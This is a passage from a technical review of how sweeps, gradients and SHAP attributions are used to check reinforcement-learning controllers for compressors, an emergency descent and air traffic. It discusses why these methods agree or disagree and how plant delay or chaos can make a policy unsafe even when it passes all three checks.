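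Bezold and colleagues noticed that compressor levels began to overlap with forecasts in the more complex setups, and suggested that interactions between inputs were the likely cause. They still concluded that pressure and the first forecast dominate and that compressor levels are secondary. The numbers support this for pressure, but in 3C5F both methods ranked compressor level 3 third, ahead of four of the five forecasts, with 0.60 from SHAP and 0.34 from the gradient. In 3C1F, the methods ranked the minor inputs differently, with SHAP putting compressor level 1 last and the gradient putting it third.

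Engineers could have settled the 3C3F disagreement with a sweep that varied compressor level 1 at several pressures and forecasts and recorded how far the commands moved. The published sweeps varied only pressure and forecast, so they did not test compressor level 1, the input on which the other two methods disagreed. Bezold and colleagues call for a closer investigation of the compressor levels.

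### An agent after five iterations

The team also applied SHAP to a 3C3F policy after only five training iterations, to see whether it could distinguish a good policy from a bad one. A compressor level was the most important input, and pressure and the forecasts mattered much less. Bezold and colleagues took this to mean that attributions are meaningful only once an agent has learned plausible control logic.

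The comparison addresses a reasonable concern. If pressure had also ranked first for the untrained policy, the ranking might have reflected the simulator or the input ranges rather than anything the policy had learned. The team says SHAP incorrectly identified the compressor level as the untrained policy's most relevant input. But SHAP may have correctly described a bad policy that had not yet learned to use pressure.

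The test was also easy, because a few minutes in the simulator would probably have exposed such a policy anyway. An engineer preparing a safety case would be more interested in a test of two fully trained policies that both run well in ordinary conditions, one of which has a fault.

### Memory, summed commands and feedback

The published description of the compressor study suggests several further gaps, one of which concerns memory. The network contains an LSTM, which carries information from one step to the next, so its action can depend on what happened earlier as well as on the current readings. But the sweeps, gradients and SHAP analysis used individual states, and Bezold and colleagues call the policy Markovian, meaning that its action depends only on the current state. A policy with an LSTM fits that description only if the memory has no effect or counts as part of the state.

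If the memory has an effect, the test results depend on what it contained. Starting each test with an empty memory would show how the policy behaves just after start-up, but it might respond differently to 7.9 bar after ten minutes of falling pressure.

*Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller* (2026) describes a way to test this. The researchers ran 21 episodes in which they reset a walking robot's memory before every decision. They also saved the inputs and memory at 252 moments in normal runs, then replaced one part at a time, such as the depth image or part of the memory, and measured how the action changed. The compressor team could similarly save the LSTM's memory during the representative day and start its perturbation tests from those saved states.

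Another gap is that SHAP explained the sum of all the setpoints, which hides shifts of load between machines. Compressor levels are the inputs most likely to cause such shifts, because they show which machines are already running. They may therefore have appeared secondary partly because the outputs were added together. The hidden shifts matter for the plant because the fixed-speed compressor has a limit on how often it can switch.

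The study also includes SHAP values over time, along what Bezold and colleagues call representative closed-loop trajectories. They varied demand at constant pressure in one scenario, and in the other they held demand constant while the pressure followed a preset wave. In a running plant, the compressors' output would change the pressure. Here it couldn't, so even a bad command would not have affected the next input. These are therefore open-loop checks arranged in time order. Pressure's contribution stayed positive throughout, although the earlier plots show a negative contribution at high pressure, so the wave probably stayed below the most important range, where the policy cuts production hardest.

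Jagtap warns that tests on a learned flow controller must take feedback into account. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) does this for robot policies that combine camera images with language instructions. It groups the inputs by type and by phase of the task, then reruns the policy and its environment with different combinations of these groups. The Shapley values therefore include the effect of one action on later observations. Each combination requires a whole run, whereas ordinary SHAP needs only another pass through the network.

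The reward raises a different problem. The pressure penalty, as printed, is

α · max(0, p/p_ref − 1)

where p_ref is the reference pressure and α sets the strength of the penalty. Pressure 5% too high costs 0.05α, but pressure 5% too low costs nothing. Since running compressors costs electricity, the highest possible reward under the printed formula would come from switching everything off and letting the pressure fall.

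The trained policy doesn't do this, because it raises output when the pressure is low. So the training probably included something that the formula omits, such as a penalty for pressure on either side of the reference or a rule that ended runs early when the pressure fell too low. Bezold and colleagues describe the penalty in words as discouraging deviations from the reference, which fits a two-sided penalty. Someone assessing the controller would need to know which it was, because a loss of air pressure can stop a factory's tools. SHAP can show that the policy reacts to low pressure, but not how low the pressure gets.

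Bezold and colleagues conclude that the policy's behaviour is "physically plausible, operationally safe, and energetically reasonable" and that the approach is suitable for real-world deployment. The evidence better supports their introduction's call for more research on rare and adversarial scenarios. The study's three checks did not test failed sensors or slow valves, or search for harmful conditions, and its closed-loop evidence covers one day of normal demand.

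### An emergency descent

Raz and colleagues ran most of their tests in the closed loop. Their simulated passenger vehicle has no thrust. It starts at an altitude of 30 kilometres, flying at 3 kilometres per second, and must descend to 3 kilometres and level out as quickly as possible. Once a second, the policy receives the time, altitude, velocity and flight path angle (the angle of the vehicle's path above or below the horizontal) and chooses one of 11 angles of attack between −20° and 20°. The angle of attack is the angle at which the vehicle meets the air, and it controls lift and drag.

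The team trained the policy on 500,000 simulated descents. The starting conditions varied around their normal values, with standard deviations of 5 kilometres in altitude, 0.5 kilometres per second in velocity and 2.5° in path angle. The team then disturbed the flight in several ways.

| What they changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Starting conditions | All runs succeeded with changes of up to 5% in altitude, 10% in path angle and 20% in velocity |
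| Angle of attack, overridden for 5 seconds | The vehicle reached its target if this happened in the first 20 seconds, but not after 25 seconds |
| Angle of attack, with random errors | Errors within ±2° did no harm; with errors within ±4°, a failure appeared after 1,000 runs |
| Altitude reading, overwritten for 10 seconds | Little effect in the first 20 seconds if the error was less than twice the observed altitude; failure between 20 and 40 seconds |
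| Altitude reading, at random times for 5 seconds | Some errors between 0.5 and 3 times the observed altitude caused failure |

The team chose the starting conditions by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each input's distribution into equally likely intervals and takes one sample from each. This spreads a small sample more evenly than purely random sampling would. In this test, they varied all three conditions at the same time.

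The altitude tolerance is narrow, at 5% of 30 kilometres, or 1.5 kilometres. About three-quarters of the training descents would have started further than that from the normal altitude, so the policy seems to have failed under conditions well inside its training range. The tolerances are also uncertain, because each percentage in the results came from only 50 missions. Even 50 successes out of 50 are compatible with a true failure rate of almost 6%, at 95% confidence.

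The 10% figure for path angle is unclear, because the normal path angle is 0° and 10% of zero is zero. It may mean 10% of 20°, or 2°, because the spread that the team sampled, 5.33°, is the same fraction of 20° as the altitude spread is of 30 kilometres.

### The optimal benchmark

Because the descent problem is fairly simple, Raz and colleagues could also calculate the fastest possible flight with optimal control theory. That flight takes 27.1 seconds, while the learned policy took 35.5 seconds from the same start, 31% longer. The optimal flight holds the angle of attack at −20° for more than half the descent, whereas the policy used more moderate angles at the beginning. Some of the difference may come from the policy's limited choice of angles, since the optimal solution can change the angle continuously.

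SHAP and the tolerance tests could not have revealed those 8.4 seconds. SHAP shows what the policy responds to and the tolerance tests show when it stops succeeding, but neither measures how good a successful flight could have been.

The team reported this comparison for the normal starting conditions, but it would have been even more useful for the high starting altitudes at which the policy failed. It would have shown whether the optimal solution could complete the descent in the 50 seconds allowed, and therefore whether the policy or the task caused the failure. Kang and colleagues used a second trained policy to make the same distinction in their comparison of fuzzers.

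### Altitude as a state and as a reading

SHAP ranked altitude as the most important input, followed by velocity, with time and path angle much lower. The policy was also least tolerant of changes in starting altitude. Raz and colleagues treat these findings as consistent and write that SHAP helps explain why the policy withstands some disturbances better than others.

But when the engineers corrupted the altitude reading, the effect was limited. They call this counterintuitive, and it is a problem for the simple explanation that the vehicle fails from a high start because the policy depends heavily on its altitude reading. If that is right, a badly wrong reading should cause failures too.

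The engineers explain that a false altitude reading affects only what the policy observes, while a higher start changes the flight itself. This part is convincing, because a vehicle that starts 6 kilometres higher has 6 more kilometres to descend, whatever its altimeter shows. They also mention a mismatch between the false reading and the reward, which the simulator calculates from the true altitude. This explains less, because a trained policy with fixed weights no longer uses the reward.

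Timing probably matters as well. In the normal descent, the policy changes the angle of attack frequently after 20 seconds. An altitude error before then may hardly affect the command, and the policy has time to recover. A 10-second error between 20 and 40 seconds made the mission fail. The policy therefore depended on the altitude reading when it had to level out, which a ranking averaged over the flight can't show.

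The starting-altitude test only weakly confirms the SHAP ranking. If a policy ignored altitude and followed a fixed schedule of angles, altitude would have a SHAP value of zero, but the vehicle would still miss its target when it started much too high. To measure how much the policy depends on the altitude reading, an engineer has to change only that reading.

Raz (2023) returned to the same descent problem in *Test and Evaluation of AI Systems with Explainable AI and Counterfactuals*, a talk at a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission workshop. Raz pointed out that explainable AI identifies significant inputs but "does not examine what happens when such features are not present", and proposed adding counterfactual tests, in which an engineer removes the highest-ranked input or makes the lowest-ranked input the only one. For the descent policy, this would mean flying without an altitude reading.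 Raz described the idea as work in progress. A journal article on the approach, *Explainable AI and Robustness-Based Test and Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning*, followed in 2024.

### SHAP values with the same total

The 2022 study also gives SHAP values for six points on one trajectory, chosen because the angle of attack jumps there. The values at three of these points are enough to show a problem.

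| Point | Angle of attack | Altitude | Velocity | Time and path angle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | −8° | 1.28 | 3.67 | 0.62 | 5.58 |
| 34 | 0° | 3.84 | 1.42 | 0.32 | 5.58 |
| 42 | 20° | 5.37 | −0.02 | 0.23 | 5.58 |

The total is 5.58 at the other three points too. SHAP values must add up to the output minus the average output over the background set. Between points 29 and 42, the angle of attack rose by 28°, so the total should have risen by 28 if the output was in degrees, or by 7 if it was a position in the list of 11 angles, instead of staying the same. This casts doubt on Raz and colleagues' interpretation that the shift in credit from velocity to altitude shows what drove each change of angle.

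Whatever function SHAP was explaining, its output was the same at all six points, so these values can't explain the jumps. Input scaling may be the reason the output didn't change. The team normalized all the data for SHAP to between 0 and 1. If the network took altitude in metres, those inputs would have described a vehicle almost on the ground, and it might have returned the same action every time. This is only a guess, and an error in preparing the table is also possible.

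The overall ranking may come from the same calculation, which used 999 trajectories as the background and only one as the test. If so, SHAP's contribution to the agreement about altitude is doubtful. Adding four numbers in each row would have exposed the problem. The tolerance tests and the optimal benchmark aren't affected, because they used the simulated flights directly.

### Later combinations

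*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque, 2025) combined a closed-loop run with gradients. The policy steers one aircraft across a square 40 nautical miles wide, turning it 5° left or right or keeping its heading. The middle of the square has a circular no-fly zone with a radius of 5 nautical miles. In the sample flight, the aircraft went around the zone and reached its target.

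Mehmeti and colleagues calculated the gradient with respect to every input at each step. The gradients for the coordinates of the zone's centre peaked between steps 150 and 200, as the aircraft passed close to the zone. Later, the gradient for the distance to the target was the largest. They interpreted this as a shift in the policy's priority from safety to reaching the target.

However, the task places the zone's centre at the same point every time, so training never taught the network to respond correctly to even a slight change in the zone's coordinates. The sensible-looking pattern therefore isn't evidence that the policy would avoid a zone somewhere else. Moving the zone a few miles and flying again would test that directly.

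The team also differentiated the network's highest predicted return rather than its choice of turn. In Beechey and colleagues' terms, this explained a prediction, not behaviour. If moving the zone lowered the predicted return of all three options by the same amount, the gradient would be large, but the aircraft would turn exactly as before.

*Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (2026) compared two ways of estimating SHAP values and found that their results correlated above 0.99 for every single-number input except one. This agreement supports the accuracy of the faster method, but it doesn't show whether SHAP values explain the recommendations correctly, because both methods estimate the same values. Three domain experts informally judged the explanations helpful and accurate.

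Hamm (2026) measured the effect of explanations on people more systematically in *Explainable RL agents for conflict resolution in air traffic control*. The thesis combines SHAP maps of which aircraft influence a decision with heat maps of the action the policy chooses across many states, a visual method similar to the sweep. It also includes agents with explicit rules that show whether they are prioritizing the route or the avoidance of another aircraft. Among 26 participants from industry and science, understanding improved by 19% to 61%, depending on the task, and trust rose by 0.22 on a five-point scale.

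Better understanding could help a controller notice a bad decision. The rise in trust helps only if the policy deserves it, and an explanation that omits a rare fault might raise trust just as much. Researchers could test whether explanations improve safety by showing people sound and faulty policies and counting how often the explanations help them tell which is which.

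## Why do the methods agree or disagree?

In the compressor study, SHAP and the gradient both ranked pressure first in all four setups. For some policies, the methods calculate the same numbers, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Disagreement can be just as uninformative, because two methods can both be correct while measuring different things.

### One set of coefficients

Suppose a policy is linear, so that its action is a constant plus a weighted sum of its inputs:

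π(s) = b + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

In a sweep, raising input j by h changes the action by wⱼh, so the plot is a straight line with slope wⱼ. The gradient with respect to input j is also wⱼ, at every state. Because the gradient is the same all along the path, integrated gradients simply multiplies it by the input's distance from the reference state r:

IGⱼ = wⱼ(sⱼ − rⱼ)

For the Shapley value with independent sampling, each unknown input contributes its background average, μ. When only the inputs in S are known, the expected action is therefore

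v(S) = b + Σ wᵢsᵢ (for i in S) + Σ wᵢμᵢ (for i not in S)

Revealing input j replaces wⱼμⱼ with wⱼsⱼ and leaves every other term alone. This changes the action by the same amount whichever inputs are already known, so the average over all orders is also that amount:

φⱼ = wⱼ(sⱼ − μⱼ)

On a linear policy, all four methods recover the same coefficients, which the two attribution methods then multiply by each input's distance from the baseline. Running all four therefore repeats one measurement, and their agreement doesn't show that the policy is safe. They would agree perfectly about the air-tank policy with a gain of 5, even though it overshoots further at every step in the small tank.

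*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) confirmed the pattern on a linear model that predicted life expectancy from 20 facts about a country. At 100 test points, plain gradients returned the model's weights. Integrated gradients and KernelSHAP returned the weights multiplied by the input values, because they compared each input with a baseline of zero.

Real policies are not exactly linear, but some come close over part of their range. In the compressor setup with one forecast step, the plotted SHAP values for pressure formed a nearly straight line. An engineer who has seen that plot learns little more from a large gradient for pressure.

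### Agreement without linearity

SmoothGrad and C-LIME, for example, agree even when the policy is far from linear. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the inputs many times and averages the gradients at the resulting points, which requires access to the network's internals. C-LIME, a simplified version of LIME, uses the same kind of noise but fits a linear model to the outputs, so it is a perturbation test that can be run on a black box.

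Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved that the two methods converge to the same answer as the number of samples grows, provided both use the same bell-curve noise. If the noise has variance σ² in every input, both give input j the coefficient

cov(aⱼ, f(a)) / σ²

where a is the noisy input and f(a) is the output. In tests on small neural networks, the explanations nearly matched after about 100 noisy samples. If an engineer reports that a gradient method and a perturbation method independently agree, and the methods are these two, the agreement shows only that the software works and the samples were sufficient.

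But the number of samples can matter a lot. The steep switch's output rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0.5 to 0.5001. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 around 0.5, both methods should return a slope of about 4 given enough samples. With 100 samples, the fitted line has a slope close to 4, but the averaged gradient is 0 about 96% of the time because no sample lands in the narrow band. For the exact switch, the averaged gradient stays at 0 however many samples the engineer takes. The proof that the methods agree doesn't apply there because it relies on a result that doesn't hold for functions with jumps. So if these two methods disagree after a reasonable number of samples, the policy may contain a step that its gradient doesn't reveal.

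Han and colleagues extended the comparison to eight methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. They showed that each fits a linear model to the network, and that the methods differ in where they fit it and how they measure the error. The plain gradient uses points extremely close to the current state. SmoothGrad uses copies of the state with random noise added, and integrated gradients uses points on the line between the state and the baseline. KernelSHAP uses copies of the state in which some inputs are set to their baseline values.

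A linear model that fits the policy well in one region of its input range may fit badly in another. Han and colleagues proved that for any linear explanation, there is a region where its worst error is at least as large as that of the best single linear model for the whole input range. If the policy is linear, the best model's error is zero and one explanation can be right everywhere, but no linear explanation can be right everywhere for a strongly curved policy.

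Han and colleagues tested each method by changing the inputs it had ranked lowest and measuring how much the output moved, since changing an unimportant input should have little effect. KernelSHAP and integrated gradients did best when they set those inputs to zero, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad did best when they added noise. Each group did best on the kind of change that it uses in its own calculation. Replacing inputs with their baseline values is therefore a much weaker check of a SHAP ranking than it appears.

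### Two correct rankings

Gradient sensitivity and feature attribution can also rank inputs differently when they use the same coefficients. Suppose a linear policy has a gain of 2 for pressure and 1 for the demand forecast. The controller keeps pressure steady, so pressure is typically 0.1 from its background average, while the forecast is typically 0.5 from its average. Gradient sensitivity ranks pressure first because its gain is larger. Attribution that multiplies each gain by the input's distance from its average typically gives 0.2 for pressure and 0.5 for the forecast, so it ranks the forecast first.

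| | Pressure | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of a sweep | 2 | 1 |
| Mean absolute gradient | 2 | 1 |
| Typical distance from the background average | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The gradient ranks pressure first and SHAP ranks the forecast first, and both are right because they measure different things. The gradient measures how much an error in each input shifts the command, so an engineer can use it to decide which sensor has to be more accurate. An error of 0.05 in the pressure reading shifts the command by 0.1, but the same error in the forecast shifts it by only 0.05. To explain why the command varied during the day, the engineer needs SHAP, because most of the variation came from the forecast.

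Multiplying each gradient by the input's typical distance gives 0.2 and 0.5, which resolves the conflict. This calculation takes seconds and is a sensible first step when the two rankings differ, as they did for compressor level 1 in the setup with three compressors and three forecasts.

### The disagreement problem

When explanations of the same output conflict, researchers call it the disagreement problem, after *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022). Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Twenty-four thought the raw scores from different methods were not comparable, so they looked at which inputs ranked highest, their order and the signs of their scores.

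The researchers turned these criteria into six measures of agreement and used them to compare six methods. The models being explained predicted criminal defendants' risk scores, loan applicants' credit risk, the topics of news articles and the contents of photographs. For a neural network trained on the defendants' data, which had seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings of the inputs for multiple defendants. For the news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position.

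In the two sets of tabular data, plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with gradient × input, which multiplies each gradient by the input's value. Pairs with one method from each group consistently disagreed. The linear calculation predicts this, because the first group returns coefficients and the second returns coefficients multiplied by distances. The pattern also held for logistic regression, which is a linear formula followed by a fixed S-curve, so the methods can disagree even on a simple model. Disagreement was similar or stronger for the neural networks.

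Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations and asked which they would rely on if the two disagreed. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient × input in 7.0%. About a third of the reasons participants gave concerned a method's theory or how recently it was published, and another third were that one explanation better matched their intuition. Of the 14 participants who said they met such disagreements in their own work, 12 either used a personal rule of thumb or had no way to resolve them.

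Choosing between conflicting results by intuition is particularly risky in a safety case. If one method shows a controller relying on pressure and another shows it relying on an irrelevant reading, an engineer who keeps the more plausible result may discard the only sign of a fault.

### Baselines and interactions

*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) looked for causes of disagreement in simulated data, where each input's true effect was known. In one example, the output was X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ plus noise, and X₂ averaged 2. On average, gradient × input credited X₂ with about 2 because it measures from zero, while integrated gradients credited it with about 0 because its baseline was the average inputs. The plain gradient for X₂ was close to 1 at every point.

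A larger simulation, with 12 inputs and 200 repetitions, measured the correlation between each method's scores and the true effects. When continuous inputs were standardized to have an average of zero and the same spread, methods that divide the output among the inputs mostly agreed with the truth and with each other. The plain gradient's correlation with the true effects was scattered around zero. For a linear effect, this was almost inevitable, because the gradient stays constant while the effect varies with the input. Yet in a test with 20 inputs, only 10 of which mattered, the gradient identified those 10 almost perfectly when the effects were linear.

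Koenen and Wright conclude that the methods disagree mainly because they use different baselines. Their evidence supports this for the cases they simulated. However, they measured agreement by correlation, so two sets of scores that differ only by a constant shift or a change of scale count as agreeing. They also left out interactions and correlated inputs, which are both common in controllers. For example, pressure and compressor levels move together, and the right response to one depends on the other.

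*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) examines why methods that hide some of the inputs and measure the effect can disagree. If two such methods fill in hidden inputs in the same way, their results differ only because of interactions. If they treat interactions in the same way but one uses independent sampling and the other conditional sampling, their results differ only because of dependence between the inputs.

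In the earlier compressor example, the shortfall receives 30 points from a method that reveals it before demand and 70 from one that reveals it after demand. An engineer who treats this difference as noise would lose useful information about what happens if the demand forecast fails during a shortage.

Herbinger and colleagues propose splitting the states into regions within which the methods agree. Their example includes the term 3x₁x₂, where x₂ is equally likely to be −1 or 1. If x₂ is unknown, the effects of x₁ cancel and it gets no credit, but if x₂ is known, x₁ is credited with 3x₁ or −3x₁. Splitting the data by the value of x₂ removes the conflict, because x₁ has a simple linear effect in each half. In a factory, x₂ might be whether the fixed-speed compressor is already running, and the split would show that the policy follows a different rule in each case.

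### When is a conflict informative?

Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement is informative about a model only to the extent that the methods share a definition of missing inputs, a baseline, a path and a way of perturbing the inputs. Otherwise it reflects those choices. They propose four steps for investigating a conflict:

1. Check that both methods explain the same single output and divide the inputs in the same way.
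2. Compare how the methods treat missing inputs, and which baselines they use.
3. Measure each method's numerical error by comparing it with a longer calculation.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the outputs, inputs and baselines match and numerical error doesn't explain the conflict.

For a controller, step 1 would detect a comparison between SHAP values for the sum of all the setpoints and gradients for one compressor, or between the network's raw output and the command after clipping. Step 2 would detect two SHAP plots with different baselines, such as a quiet night and an average day. Step 3 would detect that integrated gradients had missed a narrow switch because the sample points were too far apart.

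The protocol is useful, but the principle behind it is too strict if taken literally. The 30-point and 70-point credits for the shortfall come from different methods, but the gap between them reflects a real property of the policy, as does the disagreement between a steep fitted line and sampled gradients of zero. In both cases, the engineer knows how the methods differ and can work out how much their results should differ for a simple policy. For a linear policy, each SHAP value should equal the gradient multiplied by the input's difference from its background average. If it doesn't, and the sampling error is small, the policy isn't linear between the background and the current state.

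An engineer should calculate how much disagreement a difference in method would produce before dismissing conflicting results as the effect of that difference. Any disagreement beyond that amount needs another explanation.

### Training a model so that its explanations agree

Changing the model can also make disagreement rarer. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks to classify the data correctly and to make the plain gradient and integrated gradients correlate. A setting between 0 and 1 controlled the weight of the second goal.

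When training gave equal weight to the two goals, the share of input pairs that the gradient and integrated gradients ranked in the same order rose from 87% to 96% on a set of housing data. Agreement also rose between methods that the training had not used. For SmoothGrad and LIME, it rose from 56%, barely above the 50% expected from random rankings, to 79%. On electricity-market data, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, and the networks still did better than linear models.

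The researchers checked whether the training had made the explanations meaningless. They added random inputs with no predictive value and counted how often an explanation put at least one of them in its top five. On the electricity data, this happened in 11.8% of LIME explanations for ordinary networks and 9.1% for the networks trained to agree. The highest rate for an ordinary network was 43.1%, using SmoothGrad on bank-marketing data, and it fell to under 1% with the training. So the explanations still distinguished useful inputs from useless ones, sometimes better than before.

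The networks also became more nearly linear. But when Schwarzschild and colleagues made networks more linear by penalizing large weights instead, agreement hardly improved. A likely reason is that some methods multiply by distance and others don't, so their rankings can differ even for an exactly linear model.

Agreement obtained this way is weak evidence that a controller is safe. The training rewards agreement, so it can produce agreement whether or not the policy handles the plant well. The air-tank policy with a gain of 5 is already linear, so training it for agreement would not favor a lower gain for the small tank. The second goal does not take tank size, delays or pressure limits into account.

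Such training could remove behaviour that the plant needs. A policy that shuts the compressors off just below the pressure limit has a sharp threshold, and the gradient and integrated gradients will often disagree near it. Replacing the threshold with a gentle slope would raise agreement, but the compressors might then run for too long. The experiments used classifiers, so they don't show how often this would happen. A smoother policy may well be easier to analyse or less sensitive to noise, but engineers can measure those benefits directly instead of inferring them from agreement.

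### What agreement supports

Rankings can sometimes easily agree by chance. If two methods ranked seven inputs at random, their top fives would have 71% of their inputs in common on average. With four inputs, as in the emergency-descent study, two random rankings would put the same input first one time in four. An engineer should work out how often chance would produce a match before treating it as meaningful.

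Comparing values is a more demanding test. Suppose that at hundreds of sampled states, each SHAP value is close to the gradient multiplied by the input's distance from its background average, and that sweeps through those states have matching slopes. A sampling mistake, a badly chosen number of integration steps or a mislabelled output would probably have spoiled the match. The engineer then has a stable description of which inputs move the policy's action over the sampled states, in which direction and by how much.

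That description can be useful in a safety case. For example, engineers can use it to get a gain to combine with a model of the plant, or to compare a retrained policy with the previous one. But it doesn't cover states outside the sample or how the policy's response affects the plant.

Agreement between the methods also can't justify assuming that the policy is simple between the sampled states. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that common explanations of single decisions reveal little about a function unless the user can assume that it is simple or robust. The methods could agree at the sampled states even if the policy had a narrow fault that they all missed.

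### Which conflicts deserve investigation

*XALIGN* (2026), which presents a visual tool for comparing explanations, lists nonlinear boundaries, interactions, a lack of data and unstable local behaviour as possible causes of conflict. Each of these could matter for a controller, and an engineer can usually identify the cause with a few direct tests.

| Conflict, after matching outputs and checking sampling error | Possible cause | Test |
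|---|---|---|
| SHAP differs from the gradient times the distance from the background average | A threshold, saturation or an interaction | Sweep from a typical state to the current one |
| A line fitted to noisy inputs is steep, but sampled gradients are near zero | A jump or a very narrow ramp | Sweep in ever finer steps around the change |
| An input's effect depends on which others are known | An interaction | Repeat the sweep at several values of the other inputs |
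| Independent and conditional SHAP values differ | Correlated inputs, or an unusual response to impossible combinations | Shift one sensor's reading and leave the rest alone |

The first conflicts to investigate are those near the plant's limits, especially where the methods disagree about direction. Suppose a policy makes 3 units of air on average over a background set centred on 7.5 bar. At 7.9 bar it makes 1 unit, so pressure has a SHAP value of −2, and the policy looks as if it responds sensibly to high pressure. But suppose the gradient at 7.9 bar is +2 units per bar. Multiplying it by the 0.4 bar distance from the centre gives +0.8, which has the opposite sign to the SHAP value.

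Both results are correct. At 7.9 bar the policy produces less than its average, but it has started to increase production again as pressure rises. A ranking based on absolute values would hide this conflict. A sweep from 7.5 to 8 bar would show where the response reverses, and closed-loop runs starting near that point would show whether the tank then exceeds its limit.

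## How can a controller pass all three checks and still be unsafe?

In open-loop use, the results of sweeps, gradients and attributions depend only on the policy and the test inputs. Safety also depends on the plant and on which of its states count as harmful. The same policy can therefore be safe on one plant and unsafe on another, with identical results on all three checks. A safety judgment based only on those results would be the same for both plants, so it would be wrong for one of them.

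The two air tanks showed this for a plant that responds more strongly to each command. It is also true when the plant responds just as strongly but slightly later.

### One policy, two plants

Let x be a plant's distance from its target, and suppose each command u shifts it directly:

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t)

The policy is u(t) = −1.2·x(t), which pushes the plant towards the target and slightly overcorrects. Substituting it into the plant's equation gives x(t+1) = −0.2·x(t), so the error changes sign and shrinks by a factor of five at each step.

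In a second plant, the actuator takes one step to carry out a command:

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t−1) = x(t) − 1.2·x(t−1)

To find out whether the error grows, look for a solution in which each step multiplies x by the same number z. Substituting x(t) = zᵗ gives the characteristic equation

z² − z + 1.2 = 0

Its roots are 0.5 ± 0.975i. Because they are complex, the error swings from one side of the target to the other. Their magnitude is √1.2, or 1.095, so the swings grow by about 9.5% per step. In the table, both plants start at x = 1 with no command pending.

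| Step | Error without delay | Error with one step of delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.04 | −0.2 |
| 3 | −0.008 | −1.4 |
| 4 | 0.0016 | −1.16 |
| 5 | −0.0003 | 0.52 |
| 6 | 0.00006 | 1.91 |
| 9 | about 0 | −2.55 |
| 12 | about 0 | 3.33 |

If harm begins at a distance of 3, the delayed plant reaches it at step 12. Sweeping the policy's input still gives a straight line with a slope of −1.2, the gradient is −1.2 at every state, and the SHAP value is −1.2 times the distance from the background average. None of these calculations involves the plant, so the results are identical for both plants. The results also look reassuring, because the command always points towards the target and a small sensor error changes it only slightly.

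The SHAP values would differ if the engineer took the background set from each plant's operating records. But the engineer could then see the growing swings in the delayed plant's records without SHAP.

The gradient becomes useful once the engineer knows the delay. For this kind of plant, errors die away if the gain is below 2 with no delay, below 1 with one step of delay, below 0.62 with two and below 0.45 with three. The engineer can get the gain of 1.2 from the gradient, but needs to know the plant to find the limit. Even the large air tank, where k is 0.5, would become unstable with three steps of delay.

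Whether the controller is safe also depends on what counts as harm. With no delay, the error starts at 1 and overshoots to −0.2, which may be harmless in an air tank. If x is the distance between a robot arm and a glass panel, −0.2 means the arm has gone through the glass.

### Delay in trained policies

Delays are common in real plants, and Alves Neto warns in *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) that even small ones can destabilize a stable system. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (2025) states that standard training algorithms implicitly assume the policy observes the current state and acts on it instantly. If the simulator has no delay either, training never penalizes a gain that is too high for the real plant.

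*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation* (Wafi, 2026) describes this problem in a trained network. The policy learned to control a slow simulated process through a sticky valve, with no delay. With its weights fixed, it then ran on the same process with delays of 5 to 300 seconds. It worked with delays below about 20 seconds and did worse with longer ones. Wafi also changed the process so that it would run away from its target if left alone. At a delay of 10 seconds, the policy performed worse on this process than on the original.

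Two conventional controllers also deteriorated as the delay grew, so the problem isn't specific to neural networks. Wafi then added a Smith predictor, which uses a model of the plant to correct the policy's feedback for the delay. This removed most of the delay's effect on the runaway process in the tested cases, without changing the policy's weights.

### Small errors that grow

An error can also grow when there is no delay, if the policy and plant together amplify it. Lyapunov exponents measure this. Start two runs a tiny distance d(0) apart and let d(t) be the distance between them after t steps. The largest exponent is

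λ = (1/t) · ln(d(t)/d(0))

in the limit of a long run and a very small initial distance. If λ is negative, the runs converge. If it is positive, they separate exponentially. For the two plants above, λ is −1.61 without delay and +0.09 with it.

A system has one exponent for each dimension of its state. If the largest exponent is positive but their sum is negative, the system is chaotic, meaning that nearby runs separate but stay within a bounded region. If the sum is also positive, as it is for the delayed plant, the system is unstable.

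Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, estimated these exponents for trained policies. They shifted the state by 0.0001 in each of its dimensions and ran the system for 1,000 steps. Every 10 steps, they measured how much each shift had grown, then reset the shifts to their original size and made them perpendicular again, because otherwise they would all soon line up with the direction of fastest growth. The exponents are the average logarithmic growth rates, computed from 20 starting states for each policy.

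They tested three training algorithms (SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3) on seven simulated tasks. The three simple tasks were moving a point to a target, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging the pole up. In the other four, a two-legged walker had to stand, walk or run, or a cheetah-like robot had to run. The SAC and TD3 policies were stable on the simple tasks, while Dreamer V3's were mildly chaotic. All three algorithms produced chaos on the other four tasks. The largest exponent was zero on every task when the controller did nothing, so the chaos came from the policies acting on the robots.

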